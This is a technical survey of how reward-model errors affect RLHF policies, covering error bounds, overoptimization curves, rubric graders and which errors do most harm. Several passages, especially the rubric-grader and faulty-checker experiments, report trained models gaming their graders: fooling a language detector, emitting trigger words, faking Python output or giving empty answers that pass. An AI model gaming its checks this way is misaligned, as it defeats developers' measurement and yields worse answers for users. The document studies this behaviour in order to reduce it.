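Developers usually know a reward model's average error on some sample of outputs, often drawn from the reference policy. To find out what this implies for a trained policy, write w for the factor by which training multiplied an output's probability. The mean absolute error under the new policy is the average of w × |e| under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

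mean absolute error under new policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under reference policy

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. It measures how unevenly training has changed the probabilities. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) uses this inequality, up to constants, to analyze how to select outputs with an imperfect reward model.

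Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a case that shows how large the increase can be. The reference policy almost always gives good answers, with a true reward of 0. It occasionally gives bad ones, with a true reward of −1, which the reward model scores above the good ones. If bad answers make up 1% of outputs and receive a score of +1, the average error on the reference policy's outputs is only 0.02, and the root-mean-square error is 0.2. Training at β = 0.2 nevertheless produces a policy that gives bad answers 60% of the time. Its average error is 1.2, which is sixty times the original and slightly below the maximum under the inequality. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is just 2.1 nats.

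Removing 20% of this error reduces the share of bad answers from 60% to 17%. Bad answers still score higher than good ones, but the reference policy's strong preference for good answers outweighs the difference. That preference has less influence as β falls, and at β = 0.1 a policy trained against the same partly corrected reward model gives bad answers 80% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling can increase the mean absolute error by at most a factor of n. This is because an output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of this is at most n times its reference probability. If a bad answer is selected whenever one is drawn, as in the example, best-of-16 returns a bad answer 15% of the time, and the mean absolute error grows almost fifteenfold.

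The factor w is at most n and averages one, so 1 + χ² is at most n, and the inequality gives a bound of √n times the root-mean-square error. Halving every error therefore allows four times as many draws with the same bound.

These guarantees are pessimistic because they must hold in the worst case. Huang and colleagues show that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of some target policy by at least a quarter of √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error, where χ² is measured between the target and the reference policy. For best-of-n, more draws raise the chance of finding a good output but also the chance of finding one whose reward is too high. Even with the best number of draws, its worst-case loss scales with the root-mean-square error to the power of two thirds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error reduces that loss by only about 37%.

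Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success as a win rate, which is how often the selected output beats a random output from the reference policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it puts two random outputs from that policy in the wrong order. By this standard, no selection method can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Too many draws still do harm, because the part of their bound that comes from reward errors grows roughly in proportion to n. Average true reward is a better measure than win rate where rare failures do serious harm, because it reflects how bad a disastrous answer is, while a win rate counts that answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

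For the KL-penalized objective, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

largest probability ratio × variance of the error on the audit distribution / (2β)

The ratio is an output's probability under any policy on the path between the trained policy and the ideal one, divided by its probability in the audit distribution. Apart from this ratio, the bound looks like the small-error formula. In the example with 1% bad answers, the ratio is 60 if the developers audit outputs from the reference policy. It would be at most 2 if they audited a sample in which half of the answers were bad.

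No fixed level of average error is safe for every reference policy. If bad answers made up one output in a million instead of one in a hundred, the root-mean-square error would be 0.002, which would look excellent in any test. Yet at β = 0.05 the trained policy would give bad answers more than 99% of the time. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a bound on a reward model's expected error cannot in general guarantee low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best achievable true reward. Lamparth and colleagues also cite the paper as showing that remedies that act on the policy rather than the reward can fail.

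This is a worst-case result about what some reward model with a given average error could do, and a typical one may not behave this way. A small enough average error still guarantees a good policy if the reference policy gives every output a probability of at least p, because no single error can then exceed the root-mean-square error divided by √p. But for a language model, p is so small that no realistic test could establish the accuracy required. If developers could instead show that no output's error exceeds m, the loss in the penalized objective would be at most 2m at any β.

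All of these results about tilted policies assume that training reaches the optimum, which can take a long time if the over-rewarded outputs are rare. Shang and colleagues compare training on the proxy reward with training on the true reward when the two differ only on outputs that the starting policy seldom produces. They prove that for any fixed training time, the two resulting policies are nearly identical if those outputs are improbable enough at the start. This probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. A short training run may therefore leave the policy almost unaffected by a rare error that dominates the optimum. Best-of-n sampling has no such delay, because it selects an over-rewarded output the first time one appears with the highest score.

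## How does the damage grow with optimization, and how far does a better reward model delay it?

The examples in the last section involved two or three kinds of answers with known errors. A real reward model scores almost every output somewhat too high or too low, and nobody can list all the errors. But researchers can measure how quality changes as they optimize harder against the model. The resulting curves are easier to interpret once we know what purely random error would do.

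### Random error and the winner's curse

Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, conclude that people who pick the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment even if none of the estimates is biased. The disappointment is smaller if the true values differ, because the best option then often gets the highest estimate without a large error in its favor. The average disappointment is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart, according to figures that Smith and Winkler (2007) published as a correction.

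Economists often call this the winner's curse. In the 1980s, researchers tested job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the Department of Labor had the program copied at 12 other sites, it didn't raise earnings. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated the original trial and found that the estimate for the best-looking site was too high about 85% of the time. But when they corrected the actual San Jose estimate for this bias, it barely changed, so the winner's curse alone cannot explain why the program failed elsewhere. Conditions at the new sites must have differed in some way that mattered.

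A reward model may overrate the selected output by chance, or because optimization has produced outputs on which the model is less accurate.

The first effect has a simple formula if the true reward r and the error e are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's outputs. Measure both from their averages. The slope from regressing the true reward on the score is Cov(r, r + e)/Var(r + e), and independence removes the covariance between r and e, so

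expected true reward = score × Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e))

With normal distributions, this line gives the exact average true reward at every score. If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better on average.

In best-of-n sampling, the highest of n scores averages some multiple of the scores' standard deviation. The multiple depends only on n and is 1.77 for n = 16. Multiplying by the factor above shows that selection captures a share √(Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(e))) of the gain that a perfect reward model would achieve. Here are the results for 16 draws when the true reward has a standard deviation of 1:

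| Standard deviation of the error | Average score of the selected output | Its average true reward | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |

Halving the error recovers more than half of the lost true reward, and the shares lost and recovered are the same for every n. The KL-penalized objective gives the same shares when policies are compared at equal KL divergence. At a fixed β, independent error leaves the average true reward unchanged but moves the policy further from the reference policy, because the policy also optimizes for the errors. If the error and the true reward have equal variances, the policy's KL divergence doubles.

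Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward a prior expectation, as the formula does. This makes the forecast unbiased. If all outputs have the same error variance, however, all scores shrink by the same factor and the same output still ranks first. Shrinkage improves the choice only when developers know that some scores are less reliable than others.

### Why a falling curve points to other errors

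Under this model, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. Optimization raises true reward less than it raises the score, but more optimization never makes the outputs worse. If true reward falls as optimization continues, that is therefore a sign of some other kind of error.

The other kind of error need not be related to quality. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it adds a bonus of 10 standard deviations to one output in 1,000, regardless of quality. The highest-scoring of 100 draws is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical output. With 3,000 draws, about three have the bonus, the best of those is usually selected, and the average advantage drops to 0.9 standard deviations.

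Errors can also grow as outputs become more extreme. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of a reward model trained on answers that are always better when they are longer. The model may learn to reward length without limit, even though extra length stops helping beyond the range of those answers.

### Curves measured against a gold reward

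Most later work on overoptimization stems from a paper by Gao and colleagues. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human labelers. For each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, the one this gold reward model scored higher was labeled as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold reward.

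The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward continued to rise. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d × (α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d × (α − γ log d)

Here α governs the initial gain and γ governs how fast errors erode it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

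The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ), where the gain is α²/(4γ). The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. If a better reward model halved γ and left α unchanged, the peak gain would double and would occur at four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1), which can be very sensitive to γ. For example, if α is twice γ, reducing γ by a fifth moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 20 and raises the peak gain by about a third.

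Larger reward models did better with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The coefficients for best-of-n improved roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each doubling in size helped by about the same amount. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes and only γ fell as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model gave about the same early gains but kept them going for longer.

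More training data also helped, though the researchers found no equally clean rule for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave none. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

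These regularities are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt may not follow them. When one policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best-of-10 answer was "A sponge". With 100 draws, a small proxy reward model gave its highest score to a description of a tornado. That score was almost four times the sponge's, but the gold model scored the tornado answer below average. With 30,000 draws, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge.

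Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxies were trained on, because independent normal error could not have produced it. They also warn against comparing methods by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, although the two methods looked similar when plotted against the proxy reward.

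They acknowledge that their design leaves out one source of error. It treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so any bias the gold model learned from human labelers doesn't count as an error. If InstructGPT's labelers overrated confident answers, a policy could score well on both the proxy and the gold reward by becoming more confident.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new outputs and retrain the reward model. Under the reinforcement learning formula, k rounds add γd log k to the final gold reward if the coefficients stay constant across rounds, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with a gold reward model. Overoptimization decreased with each iteration, but the improvements began to level off after three.

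### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and fit the policy straight to the comparisons. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, the score in the Bradley-Terry formula is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. Removing the separate reward model doesn't guarantee that there is nothing left to exploit.

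Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump-shaped curves. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. With loose KL constraints, most runs did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. Correcting for length did not remove the pattern.

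Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and that is the form of their best-of-n formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow a particular equation.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, and the larger models overoptimized less. Gao and colleagues, in contrast, found that policy size hardly matters. The results probably differ because in direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy scores responses less accurately.

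This happens because the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Rafailov and colleagues describe a prompt with three possible answers. Two labelers disagree about which of the first two is better, and nobody rates the third. DPO's training loss is lowest when the first two are equally probable, but it doesn't determine their combined probability. The loss is therefore just as low for a policy that nearly always gives the unrated third answer as for one that splits its answers evenly between the first two.

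### What more preference data can buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the gain depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a rule: with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. Someone chooses which pairs to compare before knowing anything about their rewards, and the reference policy also ignores rewards. The gain then cannot exceed

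σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof combines two limits, the first of which comes from the KL budget. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then implies that a policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Minimizing over t gives a limit of σ√(2K).

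The second limit is the amount of comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and for all others the best guess is the average reward. A policy can at most pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses that the comparisons cover. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, so the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

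A policy can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses ranks them completely. If the policy then draws about eᴷ of the relevant ones at random and returns the highest-ranked, it comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound for large M and K. Random mistakes in the labels don't change the rule, because they average out over each response's many comparisons, but it takes more data for the rule to apply.

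The best KL budget is therefore around log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization without further gain. If every response is relevant (p = 1), the best budget is about 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 nats for 300,000. The leading term, √log M, is only 40% larger for the second dataset, which has 500 times as many comparisons. To double that term, developers would have to raise the number of comparisons to its fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion.

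The researchers tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward under best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 draws, then repeated the analysis with tilted policies.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are too close to tell apart, and log M fitted this proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, √log M fitted the larger proxies better. The evidence is very strong that returns diminish sharply, but weaker that they follow √log M exactly. The experiment also used only selection and reweighting, not actual training.

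In the theoretical construction, scarce data limits the gain but doesn't reverse it. The proxy reward in that construction is the expected true reward given the comparisons, which is the shrunken estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend. This estimate is right on average, even for the output with the highest score. The declines in real experiments show that trained reward models don't shrink their scores this way on outputs their data hardly cover.

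The rule covers only errors caused by too little data. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiments, a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, but these errors were random, with no systematic bias, and were most likely when two responses were nearly equal in quality. More data would not remove a bias that all labelers share, such as a fondness for confident answers. A reward model might not learn that bias clearly enough from the first 600 comparisons for a policy to exploit it, but it would from 300,000.

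### Rubric graders

Policies can also exploit rubrics, which might seem harder to exploit than a single learned score because they list what an answer should contain. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate medical benchmark, where both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger Claude model graded its answers. The score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

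One grader may simply be more generous than the other, so a gap between their scores doesn't prove exploitation. A constant difference in generosity would shift a whole curve without changing its shape, so Yang and colleagues look at how the gap changes. They note that this argument fails if the gold grader's errors change as the policy changes. Grading on a random subset of the criteria at each step reduced the later decline on science questions from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18, but hardly changed the peak.

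Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak grader with a strong one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against each grader. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

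With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The winner's curse accounts for some of these rejections, since a criterion is counted only if the grader has just passed it. The rising share does not by itself show that quality fell, because it could also rise as genuine improvements run out. Quality did fall on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. There, the score of the model trained against the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained against the strong grader was still improving at the end.

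The weak grader wrongly passed about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes, such as passing an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Switching to the stronger grader reduced each kind of mistake by roughly the same factor.

The strong grader could not correct the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of three models to compare answers to medical questions from before and after training with that grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

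About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including certain content, and little of it penalized false or irrelevant material. HealthBench has a similar though milder imbalance, which may be why its scores kept rising. The strong grader reduced but did not eliminate the loss in overall quality, as judged without rubrics. Quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine instead of 2.26, and by 0.31 in science instead of 1.65.

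### More accurate judges can be worse teachers

Letting a judge reason before it gives a verdict is another way to reduce its errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges (1.7 billion parameters) that reasoned first with ones that did not. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges quickly earned high rewards from them, while the policies' gold scores collapsed. Policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a higher peak gold score and eventually declined too, but by less.

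*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite in creative writing. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings from the gold judge. In one comparison of 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with a trained judge that answered immediately peaked at a rating of 961. With a trained reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had received no special training.

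The experiments differ in task and training method, so they don't directly contradict each other. The choice of gold judge may also matter. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that answers immediately, while the other experiment used a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b. In both experiments, policies did better when the training judge matched the gold judge in this respect, perhaps because the two judges shared some errors. Raychev and colleagues tried a different gold judge in a limited follow-up, but the results were inconclusive.

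Their experiment also distinguishes larger reward models from more accurate ones. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. But some partly trained reasoning judges produced better policies than their later, more accurate versions. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found that, among models of the same size, how accurately a policy's implicit reward ranked held-out answers was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. Raychev and colleagues point out that a fixed test measures how often a judge disagrees with the gold judge, but the effect on training also depends on which outputs the two disagree about.

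## Which errors do the most harm during training?

Errors of equal size can have opposite effects on training. Suppose a policy's answers score 0.5 on average, and one kind of answer should score 0.4. If the reward model scores these answers 0.2 too low, training correctly makes them rarer, but if it scores them 0.2 too high, training makes them more common. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang and colleagues divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones.

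Their proofs again assume one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty, and they use a linear softmax policy. Each output has a fixed vector of features, and its logit is the sum of those features weighted by the policy's parameters. The output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

### Low-scoring and improbable outputs

An output's advantage is its proxy reward minus the policy's current average. In the simplest case, the feature vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, so learning about one output does not affect the logits of the others. Then

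rate of change of an output's logit = its probability × its advantage

Training with exact gradients never lowers the average proxy reward. An output that scores below the average at the start therefore stays below it, and its logit only falls. If the average is 0.5, it makes little difference whether a poor answer scores 0.1 or 0.4. Wrongly scoring an output below the average does real damage only if that output is one of the best. When outputs share features, however, a low-scoring output can gain probability because it resembles high-scoring ones.

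Each output's influence is proportional to its probability, which is why errors on improbable outputs barely affect a short training run. By Shang and colleagues' bound, if no error exceeds Δ, the policy stays within ε of the one trained on the true reward until time T, as long as the wrongly scored outputs start with a total probability of at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

Here B is the length of the longest feature vector, and ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of outputs. Time is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. If B and Δ are 1 and ε is 1%, the limit is about one in a million for T = 1 and one in 24 billion for T = 2. Halving the error only doubles the limit, and training for another 0.07 units of time cancels that gain.

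This is a worst-case guarantee, and the real delay can be much longer. If outputs share no features, a rare output that scores one point above all the others needs about 1/p units of time to take over, where p is its initial probability, so an output with p = 1/1,000 needs about 1,000 units. Language models do share features between outputs, so a rare error may spread sooner.

### When underpaying a mediocre output helps

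Suppose 91% of a policy's answers are mediocre, with a true reward of 0.8, while 8% are bad, with a reward of −1, and 1% are excellent, with a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.66, so excellent answers have an advantage of 0.34 and mediocre ones 0.14. But mediocre answers are so much more common that their logit rises 38 times as fast, so the share of excellent answers shrinks at first. By the time nearly all answers are mediocre, the few excellent ones left have an advantage of only 0.2.

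Now suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre answers −1. The average drops to −0.98, only the excellent answers score above it, and their share grows from the start. If each kind of answer is a single output, training on the true reward takes more than a hundred times as long as training with this error to make 90% of the answers excellent. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best output becomes rarer. Training eventually ends in the same place with or without the error.

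The same mechanism can make a moderate overestimate of an answer's reward harmful. If a common but bad answer scores 0.8, the policy can get stuck on it for just as long, even though the excellent answer still scores highest.

Similarity between outputs can weaken or reverse these effects. If mediocre and excellent answers share many features, learning to give one also helps the policy give the other, and rewarding mediocre answers may be necessary for the policy to reach excellent ones. If their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the excellent answers.

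Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a small Qwen model by adding two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one. The all-or-nothing reward taught the model both instructions in about half of the runs, but in the rest it learned neither.

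### Ignoring harmless mistakes in tests of reward models

If some errors are harmless, a good test of a reward model should not count them. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better output gets the higher score. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse outputs in the comparison score below the policy's average.

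In one experiment, four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters were trained against each of 13 reward models, and a separate gold reward model measured quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable outputs did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should.

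A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy trained against it. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward gave an OLMo model the largest gain, but it lowered the gold reward of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.9 points, while the other twelve raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's answer to the original's on only 0.9% of prompts. The developers would not have foreseen this from either accuracy measure, since the reward model's ordinary accuracy was 83%, higher than that of seven of the others, and its harm-aware accuracy for the Llama model was an unremarkable 85%.

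### False positives and false negatives

Developers who use a pass-or-fail checker can try to reduce false positives (wrong answers that pass) or false negatives (right answers that fail). If the errors are random, the choice makes only a modest difference. *Rate or Fate?* compared the two on programming problems, keeping the difference between the pass rates of right and wrong programs at 0.3. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final score was 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

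One possible reason is that standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.48 if 60% of wrong answers pass and 10% of right ones fail, but 0.34 if those two rates are swapped. Right answers pass 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones in both cases, so the smaller standard deviation gives a stronger signal. On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, false negatives weaken the signal more than false positives do.

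False positives matter much more than false negatives if developers sample answers until one passes and then fine-tune on it. Suppose a policy is right 10% of the time, and the checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. Only 47% of the answers that pass are right. Removing every false negative raises this to 53%, while removing half of the false positives raises it to 64%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier research showing that false positives limit what this kind of resampling can achieve, no matter how much compute it uses.

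The difference is largest when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers using a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker marked correct answers in a common format as wrong, the policy stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker. Training still worked even when the checker rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

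Next, Gupta and Joshi made the checker pass any answer containing a particular word. They report that accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The policy that learned to say "Certainly" still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but improving would have earned it little extra reward. The other policy wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result.

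Egashira and colleagues found that two measurements taken before training largely explain these outcomes: how often the policy already produces the trigger, and whether answers with the trigger are better or worse than average. Common triggers led to collapse if they accompanied worse answers and to a plateau if they accompanied better ones. Rare triggers died out if they accompanied worse answers, but could still spread if they accompanied better ones, because the policy learned them together with correct reasoning.

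The same experiments show that a partial correction can backfire. One checker accepted any answer within a certain margin of the right number, and training against it led to a plateau. Restricting the margin to one side, either above or below the right number, made the checker pass fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained policy was worse. The one-sided margin apparently taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate systematically. Developers who noticed and fixed only the overestimates would have created the same one-sided margin.

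Some false positives outside the laboratory can't be exploited. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged. Chance can also affect whether training fails. In another experiment they describe, training against an AI judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge passed.

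### When the errors follow the policy

In self-rewarding methods, the errors are tied to the policy's own most common answers. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* (2025), the first version of *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a small Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic problems. They started from correct rewards and added different kinds of errors.

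More errors slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy. For the same total amount of error, accuracy was higher when more of the errors were false negatives and fewer were false positives. Errors correlated with the policy's own answers did substantially more harm than the same amount of error unrelated to the policy. But tying the reward to the most common answer helped on questions where that answer was right.

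In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the model with its own most common answer as the answer key, and used the true answers to correct some of the wrong rewards at each step.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives, no false positives | 74.8% |

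Correcting 30% of the false positives had as much effect as correcting every false negative. But there are at least as many false positives as false negatives, because a wrong answer can become the key only if it is at least as common as the right one, so the comparison isn't between equal numbers of errors.

But each false positive should also matter more than each false negative. In the earlier example, 60% of the answers to a question agree on a wrong number and 30% are right. Correcting all the false negatives gives both groups the same reward, so training doesn't favor the right answer. Correcting all the false positives leaves every answer with a reward of zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the question. The policy then learns only from questions where its most common answer is right, which was enough for 96% accuracy.

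Correcting the first 10% of the false positives added 9 points, while correcting the last 50% added only 13. This is surprising, because a wrong majority answer that loses a tenth of its undeserved rewards still earns 0.9 on average, and the right answer still earns nothing. The correction may have slowed the policy's drift toward unanimous wrong answers, giving close votes time to shift to the right answer. Tan and colleagues chose the errors to correct at random, so the remaining errors had no new pattern. Developers who correct only the errors they recognize may gain less.

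### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy slowly. This can happen when reward variance is low, meaning that the scores vary little across the policy's own outputs to a prompt. If all the likely outputs get nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the average reward variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

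Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against five ordinary reward models and against a flattened version of the gold reward, which kept the gold reward's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale. The flattened reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary reward models. The policy improved significantly more slowly with the flattened reward, even though the ordinary models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. In roughly the first two passes through the prompts, one ordinary reward model even worked better than the gold reward itself.

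After one pass of training, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation arose partly because the small set of reward models included the flattened reward, so it does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the gains from an inaccurate reward model leveled off sooner and could reverse.

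High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score but not in the gold reward, because it was inaccurate. In the example with mediocre answers, the true reward starts with more variance than the faulty one, but the policy learns faster from the faulty one. The true reward's variance collapses once the policy settles on mediocre answers.

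Corrections can also reduce the variance of a reward model's scores. If length accounts for four fifths of the variance, subtracting its contribution leaves only a fifth of that variance. The policy then learns more slowly and, with a KL penalty, stays closer to the reference policy, so a short test may make a good correction look bad. Multiplying the corrected scores by √5 restores the original variance. Standard GRPO makes a similar adjustment automatically.

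Rescaling cannot undo a correction that compresses some score differences more than others. Suppose developers cap the scores to remove extreme overestimates, and good and excellent answers both end up at the cap. Training then no longer favors excellent answers over good ones, even if the developers multiply the scores. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of answers, so the compression harms it only if the cap creates ties.

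### Which errors to correct first

The evidence suggests an order of priority. This order combines results from different tasks and training methods and has not been tested as a procedure, so it is a starting point.

| Error | In a short training run | In a long training run |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaying bad outputs that the policy often produces | Can cause a plateau or collapse | Same, often worse |
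| Overpaying bad outputs that the policy rarely produces | Usually little effect | Can take over the policy |
| Underpaying good outputs | Slows learning | Little effect if other good outputs score well |
| Random errors | Slow learning | Little effect, or lower quality with a KL penalty |
| Underpaying common mediocre outputs | Can speed up learning | Little effect without a KL penalty |
| Wrong scores for poor outputs that stay below the policy's average | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |

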